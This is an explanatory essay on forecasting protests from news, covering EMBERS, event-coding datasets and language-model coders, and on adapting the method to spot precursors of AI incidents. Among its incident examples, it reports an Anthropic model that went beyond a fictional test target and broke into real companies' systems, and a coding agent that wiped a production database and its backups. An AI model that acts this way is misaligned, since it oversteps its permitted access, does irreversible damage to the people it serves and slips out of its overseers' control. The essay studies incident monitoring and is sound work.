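# Using news-based protest forecasting as a model for spotting precursors of AI incidents

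## The task and the ideas it needs

Protest forecasting from news uses software to scan newspapers and other public text in bulk and estimate whether people will demonstrate in a given city over the coming days. Some versions also pick out the articles that seem to have led up to each protest, so that an analyst can check them. EMBERS, a system that Virginia Tech and its partners built, ran around the clock from November 2012 and covered ten Latin American countries. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, backed it. Several organisations compile public records of AI incidents (roughly, events in which an AI system leads to harm), largely from the news. These records cover incidents that have already happened. Applying the protest method would mean searching the news for signs of the next incident, and how well that can work depends on how much AI incidents resemble protests.

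On 27 December 2013, EMBERS issued an alert for a protest in Quito, Ecuador, on 4 January 2014. The alert gave the kind of people involved ("Ethnic"), the cause ("Energy and Resources") and a probability of 0.87. The protest took place on 2 January, two days early, and a newspaper reported it on 5 January. *'Beating the News' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) shows the alert and the event side by side as matching forms. The event form comes from the Gold Standard Report (GSR), a list of Latin American protests that analysts at MITRE, a research organisation independent of the EMBERS team, compiled by hand from newspapers.

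The AI example is *Incident 1628* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI. During a cybersecurity test, a model from the AI company Anthropic pursued a fictional target but reached real computers and gained access to a real company's systems. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July 2026, together with two similar cases. It didn't say when the incident happened, only that the earliest of the cases went back to April, so the database's editors used 30 July as the incident date. They created the entry on 8 August and have attached sixteen reports to it, including Anthropic's own account.

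The missing date matters because of lead time, the interval by which a warning comes early. The Quito alert had a lead time of six days if measured to the protest. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measure to the newspaper report, which gives nine days, and they accept any alert that precedes the report. An alert sent on 3 January, the day after the march, could still have counted. The choice of end point makes little difference in Quito, where the report came three days after the march, but for Incident 1628 the gap may be nearly four months. An alert in late June could have preceded the news by a month and still have come too late to prevent anything.

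Other entries have a firm event date but are added late. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1479* (2026) describes a woman in Florida who used a ChatGPT-generated picture of a nonexistent man to support a false report of burglary and assault on 7 October 2025. The editors created the entry on 6 May 2026, so a model trained on the database that winter would have been trained as if the incident had not happened.

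### Detecting, forecasting and finding precursors

Detection means establishing that an event has already happened. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that does this for AI. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software uses language models to sort news events that are one to four days old. Of about 1,000 AI-related events a day, it keeps around ten. Such a monitor doesn't forecast events, however well it works. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) makes the same distinction between forecasting and event coding, the work of turning a news report into a structured record of who did what to whom, where and when.

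*Modeling Precursors for Event Forecasting via Nested Multi-Instance Learning* (Ning, Muthiah and colleagues, 2016) treats forecasting as a function that takes all the articles up to day *t* and returns a yes or a no for whether a protest will happen on day *t* + *k*, where *k* is the number of days of warning.

A precursor is something that happens before an event and makes it more likely or signals that it is coming. Ning and colleagues give every article a probability *p* of pointing to the protest and call it a precursor if *p* exceeds a fixed threshold *τ*. This is a generous use of the word, because their training data had labels only for whole runs of days, so the model never learned from a person which individual articles mattered. An article that scores above the threshold is better called a candidate precursor until somebody has checked it. Before one protest for work in Argentina,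 the leading candidate was a commentary on living standards and rising poverty. Those conditions are a plausible background cause, but newspapers also print such commentaries in many weeks without protests.

A system can forecast well without finding any precursors. The baseline model, one of the five models in EMBERS, took no articles as input. It looked up which combinations of place, cause, type of protester and day of the week had occurred at least twice in the past three months of the GSR, and predicted that they would recur. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how closely alerts matched real events, it averaged 3.0 in the month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues tabulate. The planned-protest model, which searched news and social media for calls to demonstrate, averaged 2.76. These averages cover only alerts that matched some event, and the two models did not issue the same alerts, so the baseline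 was not necessarily the better forecaster. But an analyst looking for the reason behind one of the baseline's alerts would have found only that similar protests had happened recently.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. If a model learns that the makers of the most popular chatbots figure in some incident nearly every week, it will forecast another one next week and usually be right, but nobody will learn anything from the forecast. A proposal that promises early signs therefore has to be judged by the articles it identifies as signs, and a good forecasting score is only weak evidence that it chose the right ones.

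### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Before anyone can forecast AI incidents there has to be agreement on what one is. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's wording. An AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of at least one of four kinds:

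- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of an AI incident is broad enough to include deliberate misuse and an organisation's financial losses, which Perset and Aranda class as harm to property. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" but has not done so.

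Two entries from the OECD's monitor show the difference between an incident and a hazard. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an incident in which a software agent misread a routine task and wiped a company's data, which led to a 30-hour outage. The monitor classes the leak described in the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities* (2026) as a hazard because there was no sign of injury, rights violations or other harm so far.

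A near miss is an event that almost caused harm. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, while the AI Incident Database counts them as incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. For an event to count as near harm, something outside the system must have prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, the editors record near harm. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, they usually do not. A voice-cloning scam qualifies if a bank employee stops the transfer at the last moment. The definition covers "alleged" events, so the editors record public allegations without ruling on whether each one is true.

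The disagreement affects which events count as incidents. In an older coding of 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, coders marked 41 as harm caused and 15 as near misses, and could not tell for the other 44. Under the OECD's wording, those 15 would be hazards rather than incidents. This has some advantage for forecasting, because harm becomes the outcome to predict and a near miss becomes a possible precursor, but it leaves fewer outcomes to learn from. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between incident and near miss as an unsettled question. It also notes that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

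### Right alerts and wrong alerts

The remaining terms describe how often a warning system is right, and they are easiest to explain with a small table of invented numbers. Suppose a system monitors several companies and each week either raises or doesn't raise an alert for each one. Each company counts as one case per week.

| | Incident followed | No incident followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
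| Alert | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| No alert | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of cases in which the event is present (here 10 of 100, or 10%). Recall is the share of events that the system gave an alert for (8 of 10, or 80%). Precision is the share of alerts that were right (8 of 26, or 31%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flagged (18 of 90, or 20%).

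People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. In the table, only one harmless week in five set off an alert (the false positive rate), but fewer than one alert in three was correct (the precision). Precision is this low because harmless weeks outnumber the others nine to one.

The base rate depends on what counts as a case. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that Anthropic found its three incidents in a review of more than 141,000 evaluation runs. That is about one in 47,000 if each run is a case, whereas if each company-year is a case, Anthropic's 2026 counts as a positive. Both choices are valid, but a system that looked accurate on company-years might be useless on individual runs. The false positive rate is also harder to calculate than precision and recall, which require only a list of alerts and a list of events.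 It requires a count of the cases in which nothing happened, and somebody has to define those because an incident database does not contain them.

Triage means sorting a queue of alerts so that analysts with limited time see the most important ones first. An analyst with time for only ten of the 26 alerts in the table can still find all eight real ones if the order is good. Muthiah and colleagues observed that government analysts used EMBERS in two ways. Some set it for high recall, accepted many false alerts and did their own filtering, which Muthiah and colleagues call "analytic triage". Others wanted fewer, more reliable alerts because they were studying one country or testing one hypothesis.

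### The proposal and what it assumes

The proposal is to copy the design of Ning and colleagues with AI incidents in place of protests. Their project tracked 6,000 news outlets a day across Argentina, Brazil and Mexico and aimed to forecast each protest at least one day ahead. The AI version would start with an outcome record, a list of the events it treats as having happened. It would collect articles from the days before each past incident and from periods that no incident followed. A model would learn from these labelled periods which articles tend to appear before incidents. It would then score and rank each day's new articles and pass the top ones to a person, who would read them and decide whether any deserved a closer look.

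News-based protest forecasting assumes that there are many labelled events, that the record of them is reliable, that early signs appear in the news, and that analysts have time to look at them.

There were easily enough protests for a model to learn from. Muthiah and colleagues report hundreds every month, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the abundance of protests as a reason for choosing Latin America. The AI Incident Database is smaller, and its entries have little in common. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counts 148 new entries for May, June and July 2026, of which 27 concern scams and impersonation, 18 concern robotaxis, robots and other physical systems, and 11 concern AI agents and cybersecurity. The precursors of a robotaxi collision are unlikely to resemble those of a deepfake advertisement, so in practice a model would be learning from a dozen or two examples of each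 kind. The OECD's monitor collects more, somewhere between ten and thirty incidents and hazards a day (its documentation gives both figures), but it mixes the two and covers just as wide a range.

A large set of incident records can still be unreliable. MITRE's analysts went through newspapers month after month to produce a list against which others could score forecasts. Atherton describes following leads instead. Reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and earlier coverage, and as a result at least fifteen of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. He warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurred. A model trained on those entries would pick up patterns that come from his research interests as editor as well as from the incidents.

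Protest organisers need a crowd, so they have good reason to announce a protest in advance. The planned-protest model in EMBERS found these announcements by looking for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. Nobody announces an AI incident in advance, and even the company involved may not notice it at the time. Anthropic discovered its three cases only later, when it went back over its own test runs, so a newspaper could hardly have reported them in the spring. Other kinds of incident may still have precursors in the news. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance does so on a public street, and local news may well have covered earlier trouble with the same fleet.

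The need for analysts is the easiest of these assumptions to overlook. EMBERS sent about 40 warnings a day, and government analysts read them. For AI incidents, the reader might be a regulator, an insurer or a database editor, and each would want different things from the list. Sidhu and colleagues already see a burden on the people who check automated alerts inside AI companies, even though those alerts concern the company's own systems. Reading forty articles a day at ten minutes each would take one person nearly seven hours.

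## Turning news reports into coded protest events

Protest forecasting models learn from lists of past protests, and evaluators check forecasts against such lists. Event coding produces these lists from newspaper articles. For one of the earliest datasets, students, naval cadets and others read the *New York Times* and filled in all the records by hand, as Schrodt recounts in *PLOVER Event Data Ontology* (2023). Later projects used software for most of the reading. Software is far cheaper, but it makes mistakes that few of those readers would have made.

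### One sentence, step by step

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tests language models using a news sentence which reports that Salaheddine Sidhoum, an Algerian human rights activist, held a 24-hour hunger strike in prison to protest against abuses by the Algerian security forces. A coding program has to turn that sentence into a record with a source, an action, a target, a place and a date.

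The program first finds the actors. Traditional software splits the sentence into subject, verb and object, which makes Sidhoum the source of the action and the security forces its target. It then looks up both in a dictionary that gives each actor's country and role, which someone has to keep current. *Measurement of event data from text* (2025) points out that a system would mislead its users if it still coded Barack Obama as a state leader.

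Next the program matches the action to a category. For years the usual scheme was CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), which has 20 top-level categories and more than 200 in all. Each category has a list of verb phrases (*Generating Politically-Relevant Event Data*, 2016). Protest is one of the 20, and its subcategories include 141 for demonstrations, 142 for hunger strikes such as Sidhoum's, 143 for strikes and boycotts, and 145 for riots (Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues, *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, 2022).

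How a report is coded depends on its verbs as much as its nouns. Under PLOVER, the newer scheme that He and colleagues use, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, and ending one after negotiations counts as yielding. Only a strike that someone has held counts as a protest. This distinction is essential for forecasting because the announcement is a possible precursor and the protest is the outcome. A program that confuses them will include warning signs among the events it is meant to predict.

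The sentence gives the place only as a prison. Coding software picks out place names in the article and looks them up in a gazetteer, an index of the world's places. If it finds nothing narrower than Algeria, the record is of little use to a system like EMBERS, which forecast protests city by city. The sentence also has no date, so the program has to find one elsewhere in the article or use the publication date, which may be days after the strike.

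Finally, several newspapers may have covered the same hunger strike. The coder in Saraf and Ramakrishnan's *EMBERS AutoGSR* (2016) looks for duplicates by comparing the place, the date, the reason, the type of protester and whether there was violence. If one newspaper gives the day the strike began and another the day it ended, a strict comparison will list the strike twice.

### Two automatic datasets and a hand-made one

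The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) coded the world's news automatically under CAMEO, as does the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone (GDELT). DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded ICEWS from 2007 to help commanders follow and anticipate crises, and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin maintained it. ICEWS records go back to the mid-1990s and draw on a fairly stable set of news sources. GDELT goes back to 1979 and publishes an update every 15 minutes. According to Saraf and Ramakrishnan, its designers wanted to capture as many events as possible and accepted that this would produce false positives. GDELT has also kept adding sources. In *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events*, Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) warn that this makes a jump in its counts hard to interpret, since the jump may come from added newspapers rather than more protests.

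The GSR is much narrower. According to *Forecasting Social Unrest Using Activity Cascades*, social scientists and Latin America specialists compiled it from a small set of well-regarded newspapers in each country. For each protest, they recorded when and where it happened, who protested and why. They were looking for local protests, whereas ICEWS was designed with relations between states in mind.

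Much of the work in such a project goes into irrelevant articles. Saraf and Ramakrishnan found that even among articles containing a protest keyword, roughly eight report no protest for every one that does. Sports pages often produce false matches because they are full of words such as "attack".

### How far the datasets agree

Wang and colleagues first compared protest counts over time across the datasets. A correlation of 1 means that two counts rise and fall exactly in step, and a correlation near 0 means that they barely move together. Across Latin America, the average correlation between ICEWS and GDELT was 0.317. Their average correlations with the GSR were lower, at 0.229 for ICEWS and 0.222 for GDELT. The researchers also included SPEED, a University of Illinois dataset that combines software with human coders. SPEED and GDELT both recorded a protest on the same day only 17.2% of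 the time, and SPEED and ICEWS did so 10.3% of the time.

Agreement improved when protests surged, as in Venezuela in early 2014, and when Wang and colleagues used weekly or monthly counts instead of daily ones. This makes sense because every outlet covers a surge, and a weekly total usually stays the same if one dataset puts a march on Tuesday and another on Wednesday. Hoffmann and colleagues cite other comparisons with much higher correlations, including 0.84 between GDELT and ICEWS for Egypt, but that comparison covered a year of intense protest in 2011 and 2012. The lower figures are probably a better guide to ordinary days, which make up most of the days a daily forecasting system has to handle.

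The level of agreement between two datasets doesn't show which of them, if either, is accurate. For example, a dataset that listed every protest twice would correlate perfectly with one that listed each protest once. Wang and colleagues therefore also checked GDELT's records against the articles behind them. They started with 431,549 protest records up to 2 July 2014 and could retrieve the text for 344,481. After they filtered these by keyword and date and removed duplicates, 113,932 events remained that looked very likely to be protests. A machine-learning classifier classified only 49.5% of them as protests, and human coders who checked 1,000 records got roughly the same result. Only 21% of all the working links led to a real protest that was not a repeat.

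ICEWS did better. About 80% of its keyword-filtered events were protests, and fewer than a fifth of its records were duplicates.

The 21% is a harsh measure because a second report of a real protest counts against GDELT as much as a report that describes no protest. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the study, also worked on EMBERS and on a competing coder. But Hoffmann and colleagues, who had hoped to use GDELT for their own research, got a result close to the 49.5%. They drew 1,000 GDELT protest events at random from six European countries between 2015 and 2020, and four coders checked every article they could find on each event and confirmed 448.

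### Where the errors come from

Some false protest records come from a single ambiguous word. Saraf and Ramakrishnan found that GDELT had recorded a protest from an article about Pope Francis, who hoped to "demonstrate the power of prayer" by meeting the Israeli and Palestinian presidents. ICEWS recorded one from a report that the Islamic State group "demonstrated the firmness of its structure". David Lazer, another author of the 2016 study, gave Thea Singer of Northeastern University's news service the example of a candidate "protesting" a rival's comments. Another false ICEWS record came from a planned march that the Venezuelan politician Henrique Capriles had called off.

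Duplicates arise because the software works sentence by sentence and article by article. For example, when two articles on different days reported the same statement by the UN secretary-general about unrest in Turkey, GDELT recorded two events. Bigger stories produce more duplicates. *Talking to GDELT Through Knowledge Graphs* (Myers, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) uses GDELT's data from the morning in March 2024 when a ship brought down a bridge in Baltimore. Ten hours of coverage produced 371 "events" from 209 articles. Some of these would have been separate actions, such as officials' statements, but the bridge collapsed only once. Wang and colleagues note that neither ICEWS nor GDELT was designed to remove all duplicates, and that some users treat repetition as a sign of importance.

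Old protests enter the data for a related reason. A sentence about last year's march may look just like one about yesterday's, and the words that date it are often in a different paragraph. If the program then uses the publication date, it records an anniversary article as a new protest. It can also get the location wrong when an article names several places and it has to choose one. Hoffmann and colleagues found many protests in Hong Kong listed under the United Kingdom.

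Someone who opens the article can see all these errors, but checking articles won't reveal protests that went unreported. As Lazer told Singer, an event that no newspaper or similar outlet covers will be missing from every one of these databases. That includes the GSR. *Challenges and Applications of Automated Extraction of Socio-political Events from Text* (2022) criticises researchers who assume that hand-made "gold standard" data is valid without ever testing it. Some of the low correlation with the GSR may well reflect protests that its small set of newspapers missed.

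### Newer datasets and language models

ICEWS ended on 11 April 2023, according to the documentation of *icews*, a software package for downloading the data. POLECAT replaced ICEWS and covers events from 2018 onward. According to *POLECAT Documentation*, it draws on more than a thousand sources in seven languages. POLECAT uses PLOVER, which Schrodt describes as keeping only CAMEO's broad categories (he lists 16) and separately recording how an event happened (its mode) and in what context. PLOVER would code Sidhoum's strike as a protest, with "hunger strike" as its mode.

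In *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries*, Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues (2023) explain why they gave up dictionaries of verb phrases for the automated coder behind POLECAT. In a comparison using Nigerian events, a dataset built with CAMEO's dictionaries included between 0% and 30% of the events that human coders had found, depending on the event type. Translating 9,000 of the phrases into Arabic took 15 students 750 hours. The new coder instead learns each category from a few hundred labelled articles. It also processes up to about 450 words at once rather than one sentence, which helps with context and keeps it from counting an event again each time the same article mentions it.

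This hasn't solved the problem of false positives. Halterman and colleagues found that the coder assigned events too readily, so they publish only events that score above a high threshold. Schrodt, one of POLECAT's developers, said in August 2023 that it still produced too many false positives.

General-purpose language models can now do the same job from written instructions. In a test by He and colleagues, four small open models sorted 1,033 examples into 15 PLOVER categories. Their measure was macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1 and weights rare and common categories equally. Given only the category names, the models averaged 0.457, about the same as an older dictionary-based coder (0.463). Definitions, worked examples and rules for difficult cases raised the average to 0.633. A specialised system with hand-written rules for distinguishing planned,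 completed and refused actions reached 0.824.

He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the instructions without changing the definitions. On average 21% of the answers changed, but accuracy only went from 0.619 to 0.625, so the overall score alone would not have revealed the changes. A forecaster could therefore have two equally accurate versions of the outcome record that disagree about which protests happened.

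Accuracy also depends on the field being coded. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, compared GPT-4's coding with a hand-coded dataset of American protests. With a plain prompt, the model was right 84% of the time on whether police were present, but only 50% on which of six size bands the protest belonged to. It scored 55% on what the protesters did, even though the scoring ignored any extra activities it listed. Repeated runs of the same prompt gave consistent answers about police presence but much less consistent ones about size.

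Tests outside protest coding give higher figures. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) reports that the best models agreed with two expert coders on 87% to 93% of judgements about interviews with people in humanitarian need. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) reports that the best cheap models, some of which can code 50,000 posts for a few dollars, matched the reference answers 97% to 99% of the time. Those answers came from three leading models, and Haman kept only items on which all three agreed, which removed the hardest cases. Still, GPT-4 and the small models that He and colleagues tested are well behind those available at the end of 2026, so the protest figures probably understate what a language model could do now.

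Coding rules differ on what counts as a protest, and a better model would not settle the difference. CAMEO includes hunger strikes, but *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), which draws on real protest codebooks for a simulation, excludes them. Sidhoum would appear in one dataset but not the other, without either coder having made a mistake. The paper also compares ways of using the labels. Relying on model labels alone biases the results, while expert labels alone avoid the bias but give imprecise estimates because there are so few of them. Its preferred method uses model labels for everything and expert labels for a sample, which researchers then use to correct the rest.

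### Automatic inputs, hand-coded outcomes

EMBERS used both kinds of data. One of its models, described by Muthiah and colleagues, used data from ICEWS and GDELT along with food prices, exchange rates and social media activity. The project scored its forecasts against the GSR, which was coded by hand. Wang and colleagues call this hand coding difficult and expensive to scale up.

This division makes sense because errors in a model's inputs do different damage from errors in its outcome record. If GDELT's protest count is a poor guide to next week's protests, a model can learn from past results to give it little weight. The model can't correct for a bad outcome record in this way. If half of the recorded protests never happened, it learns to predict both real protests and articles that contain the word "demonstrate". The test scores are also wrong, because a forecaster that predicted every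 real protest and nothing else would appear to have missed half the events.

Automatically coded data also takes more work than it appears to when individual events need to be right. Hoffmann and colleagues started with 379,747 free GDELT records. They retrieved the articles, machine-translated 180 million characters, trained a classifier and kept only the most widely reported events. That left 6,190 likely protests. Three people checked these by hand and confirmed 3,564.

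Saraf and Ramakrishnan offer a compromise in which analysts make the coding decisions with help from software. Their program discards articles that clearly aren't about protests, ranks the rest, suggests an entry for each field and highlights the relevant sentences. At least two analysts accept or correct the suggestions. If they disagree, another analyst decides.

Coding AI incidents by hand would take less work. The GSR covered hundreds of protests a month, while the AI Incident Database adds about fifty entries a month. At that rate, a project could have two people independently code every outcome and use automatic coding for the thousands of articles that serve as inputs.

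## How EMBERS forecast protests

EMBERS sent out its alerts without anyone checking them first. It collected raw text and figures (ingest), then worked out which dates and places each text referred to (enrichment). Five models turned the results into forecasts (prediction), which the system merged and emailed to IARPA and MITRE (delivery). The project lasted from August 2012 to July 2016 and had an IARPA contract worth over $22 million, according to *Network Science*, a project page from the Discovery Analytics Center, the Virginia Tech group behind EMBERS.

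### Ingest and enrichment

EMBERS took in about 15 gigabytes of data a day. To forecast protests, it used news and blog feeds, tweets, Facebook event pages, exchange rates and the number of people using Tor, a network that hides its users' identity and location. It used other feeds, such as satellite weather data, to forecast disease outbreaks.

Enrichment began with standard language-processing software, which identified the language of each text, reduced words to their dictionary forms and picked out names of people, organisations and places. It then turned relative dates into calendar dates. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a Spanish message saying that a union would meet "mañana" (tomorrow), which the software converted to 15 January 2013.

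Places were harder to identify. Only about 5% of tweets carried coordinates, and the people who sent those tended to be better off, so the software also used the location in a user's profile and any place named in the tweet. When a news article named several places, EMBERS chose among them using weighted rules. For example, a town named directly counted for more than one that appeared only in an organisation's name.

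### The planned-protest model

The planned-protest model looked for announcements using a list of phrases in several languages, such as "plan to strike" and the Spanish *preparación huelga* ("strike preparation"). Experts supplied some of the phrases, and a semi-automatic procedure found more. The model checked whether an article contained one of them, allowing for different word forms, and then whether the same sentence mentioned a future date. If it did, a classifier estimated from the text who would protest and why. The enrichment stage provided the city.

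Suppose a newspaper prints "Teachers in Quito plan to strike next Thursday." The phrase "plan to strike" is on the list, and enrichment has already converted "next Thursday" into a date. The model can issue an alert for that day in Quito, with education as the type of protester and probably wages as the cause. If the newspaper had put the date in the following sentence, the model would not have issued an alert.

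The model used different rules for social media. To avoid false alarms, it ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets. On Facebook, it searched for public event pages containing the word "protest" or a synonym. These pages usually gave the date, and some gave the street.

This method is close to event coding, but applied to planned events. The model only has to detect that somebody has called a protest and extract the date correctly, so it doesn't need a theory of why people protest.

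### The other four models

The volume-based model estimated the probability of unrest in a whole country from many daily figures. These included how often 614 protest-related words and 192 phrases appeared in tweets, news and blogs, along with exchange rates, Tor use, and event counts from ICEWS and GDELT. The model used LASSO regression, which gives most inputs a weight of zero and keeps the few that help predict protests.

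A fixed list of words will miss new grievances, so EMBERS also had a model called dynamic query expansion. It started with a few words such as "protest" and "march", found tweets that contained them, and ranked the other words in those tweets by how distinctive they were. It added the top words to the search and repeated the process until the list stopped changing, usually after three to five rounds. A classifier then used clusters of the resulting tweets to trigger alerts. In Venezuela in 2014, the query expansion turned up protests over a toilet paper shortage.

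The cascades model tracked how a topic spread on Twitter. If someone posted about a cause and a follower posted about it soon afterwards, the model added the follower's tweet to a chain, then checked the follower's own followers, and so on. From the size and duration of these chains, it estimated the probability of a protest on the same topic the next day.

The baseline model, which forecast repeats of recent protests, always gave two weeks' notice. About two thirds of the combinations of place, cause, type of protester and weekday occurred only once in a typical three-month period. The model excluded these, so it could forecast only protests that were already fairly routine.

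### Merging, suppressing and delivering alerts

The five models shared some of their sources, so they often forecast the same protest. A program discarded an alert if an earlier one had the same place, cause, type of protester and date. If only the dates differed, and by no more than two days, it treated the new alert as an update to the earlier one.

The program also edited alerts. When a model left a field empty, the program filled it with the most likely value given the GSR. If a model predicted an improbable city, the program could replace it with the city in the surrounding area where such protests had been most common. These changes should raise the average score, but some details in an alert then came from past protests rather than from the news. An analyst who saw "Education" in an alert could not assume that any article had mentioned students or teachers.

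In the last step, suppression, a model trained on earlier alerts predicted how well each new alert would score, and EMBERS held back those with predicted scores below a threshold. This raised the most common quality score from around 2.25 to around 3.2 out of 4, but it also made EMBERS miss more protests.

The email's date counted as the forecast date. EMBERS kept a record of the messages and processing steps behind every alert, and later versions added a short summary in English. Muthiah and colleagues print the summary for a violent protest forecast for Caracas on 18 February 2014, which mentions inflation, crime and a planned march on the interior ministry. It also gives the date of an accusation by President Maduro as 16 December 2014, ten months after the forecast, so some date errors evidently reached the reader.

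### The scoring rule

MITRE scored the alerts every month under criteria that IARPA set. EMBERS had already sent the alerts, so nobody could adjust them once the outcome was known. That makes the results more trustworthy than those of the usual test, in which researchers run a model on past events.

An alert could earn up to one point for each of four fields:

- **Date:** 1 − min(*d*, 7)/7, where *d* is the number of days between the predicted and actual dates. An error of a week or more scores zero.
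- **Location:** credit either for the right country, state and city in turn, or according to the distance between the two cities, up to 300 km.
- **Event type:** a third of a point each for forecasting unrest at all, for the right cause, and for whether the protest was violent.
- **Population:** one point for the right type of protester and zero otherwise.

In an example from Muthiah and colleagues, EMBERS forecast on 3 March 2013 that people in education would protest peacefully over employment and wages in Curitiba, Brazil, on 10 March. The matching GSR event was a peaceful protest over housing on 8 March in Matinhos, 84.5 km away, also by people in education. The alert scored 1 for population, 0.66 for event type, 0.71 for date and 0.72 for location, a total of 3.09 out of 4, even though it had the wrong town, day and cause.

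The lead time was six days because it ran until newspapers first reported the Matinhos protest on 9 March, the day after it took place. As with the Quito march, an alert sent after the protest but before the report could still have counted.

To score an alert, the evaluators first had to match it to an event. An alert could match an event only if both were in the same country, the predicted and actual dates were no more than seven days apart, and the alert came before the event was reported. A stricter version also required the two locations to be within 300 km of each other. Many alerts fitted several events, so a program chose the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total quality score. The evaluators counted each paired alert as correct and each paired event as forecast.

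This is a generous way to measure precision and recall. If a country has several protests a day, almost any alert can be matched to one under the looser rule, and the two measures then mostly reflect whether EMBERS sent too many alerts or too few. The country results from Ramakrishnan and colleagues fit this pattern. Every recorded protest in Brazil had a matching alert, but 55% of the alerts for Brazil matched nothing. In Paraguay, every alert matched a protest, but 35% of the protests had no alert.

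The pairing method was also generous, since it could match an early alert with a late protest and a later alert with an earlier protest. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues required the pairs to follow chronological order, there were fewer matches and average quality fell.

### Results against IARPA's targets

IARPA set year-end targets that rose over time. The table gives the results Muthiah and colleagues report, with the targets in brackets. The probability score measures how well the stated probabilities matched what happened, and a perfect score is 1.

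| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lead time, in days | 3.89 (1) | 7.54 (3) | 9.76 (7) |
| Mean quality score, out of 4 | 2.57 (3.0) | 3.1 (3.25) | 3.4 (3.5) |
| Precision | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.94 (0.65) | 0.87 (0.80) |
| Recall | 0.80 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.65) | 0.79 (0.80) |
| Mean probability score | 0.72 (0.60) | 0.89 (0.70) | 0.88 (0.85) |

EMBERS missed its quality target every year, though by less each time, and narrowly missed its recall target at month 36. Muthiah and colleagues found the quality target the hardest to meet because a real improvement required getting several fields right at once.

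The EMBERS team was surprised to find that lead time was the easiest target to meet. They credit the planned-protest model, since organisers sometimes announce a protest weeks ahead. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that forecast quality fell as lead time increased but rose again at the longest lead times, where Facebook event pages and similar sources supplied accurate dates. The baseline model may also have contributed. It issued alerts with two weeks' notice regardless of the news, and any that were not suppressed would have raised the average lead time.

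### Comparison with past protest rates

To test whether a much simpler method would score as well, the team built a base-rate model, which issued alerts according to how often each kind of event had occurred in the previous three months. From September to December 2013, EMBERS's average score each month was between 3.12 and 3.26, while the base-rate model's was between 2.44 and 2.52. Under the stricter distance rule, the gap narrowed from about 0.7 to about 0.5. EMBERS also issued almost twice as many alerts that were right in every field.

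The base-rate model was a fairly weak comparison. EMBERS's own baseline model also relied only on past protests, and its average score of 3.0 was close to the 3.11 that Ramakrishnan and colleagues give for the full system. The other four models still mattered, because no single model produced enough alerts for high recall. But part of EMBERS's lead over the base-rate model probably came from using data on past protests better rather than from using news.

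Unusual protests are a better test of what the news adds. Muthiah and colleagues looked for combinations of country, cause and type of protester whose monthly count was more than five standard deviations from what the previous three months suggested. They found 13, including the Brazilian protests of June 2013 and the Venezuelan student protests of early 2014. They report that EMBERS consistently forecast these surges and the base-rate model did not. In an earlier version of the test, EMBERS scored nearly 0.5 higher than the base-rate model in months of major unrest, but the two were about level in quieter months such as November 2013.

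### News against social media

Muthiah and colleagues also removed sources from EMBERS to see how much each one contributed. The table shows how the results changed.

| | Quality | Lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without news and blogs | −16% | −55% | +35% | −14% |
| Without social media | +8% | +30% | +79% | −33% |

EMBERS lost more than half its lead time when it ran without news and blogs. When it ran without social media, it missed a third of the protests it had previously caught, but its remaining alerts were better and came earlier. Muthiah and colleagues explain that calls to protest often appear in traditional media, while social media is full of daily chatter. These results are encouraging for a system that would rely on news.

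Precision cannot exceed 1, so it can rise by 79% only if it starts at 0.56 or lower. The test must therefore have used a looser setting than the one that gave a precision of 0.87 at month 36, and the effects may have been smaller at that stricter setting.

### Three misses

Ramakrishnan and colleagues list the Brazilian protests of June 2013 among the system's successes. Two years later, Muthiah and colleagues qualified this, reporting that EMBERS missed the start of the protests, which followed a rise in bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais, but forecast their later growth. It also issued an alert the day before police clashed with about 5,000 protesters in Fortaleza on 27 June. Around 68% of its alerts in this period came from the planned-protest model. By then organisers were using social media and the press to call further protests, so the model had many more announcements to find than it had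 before the first outbreak.

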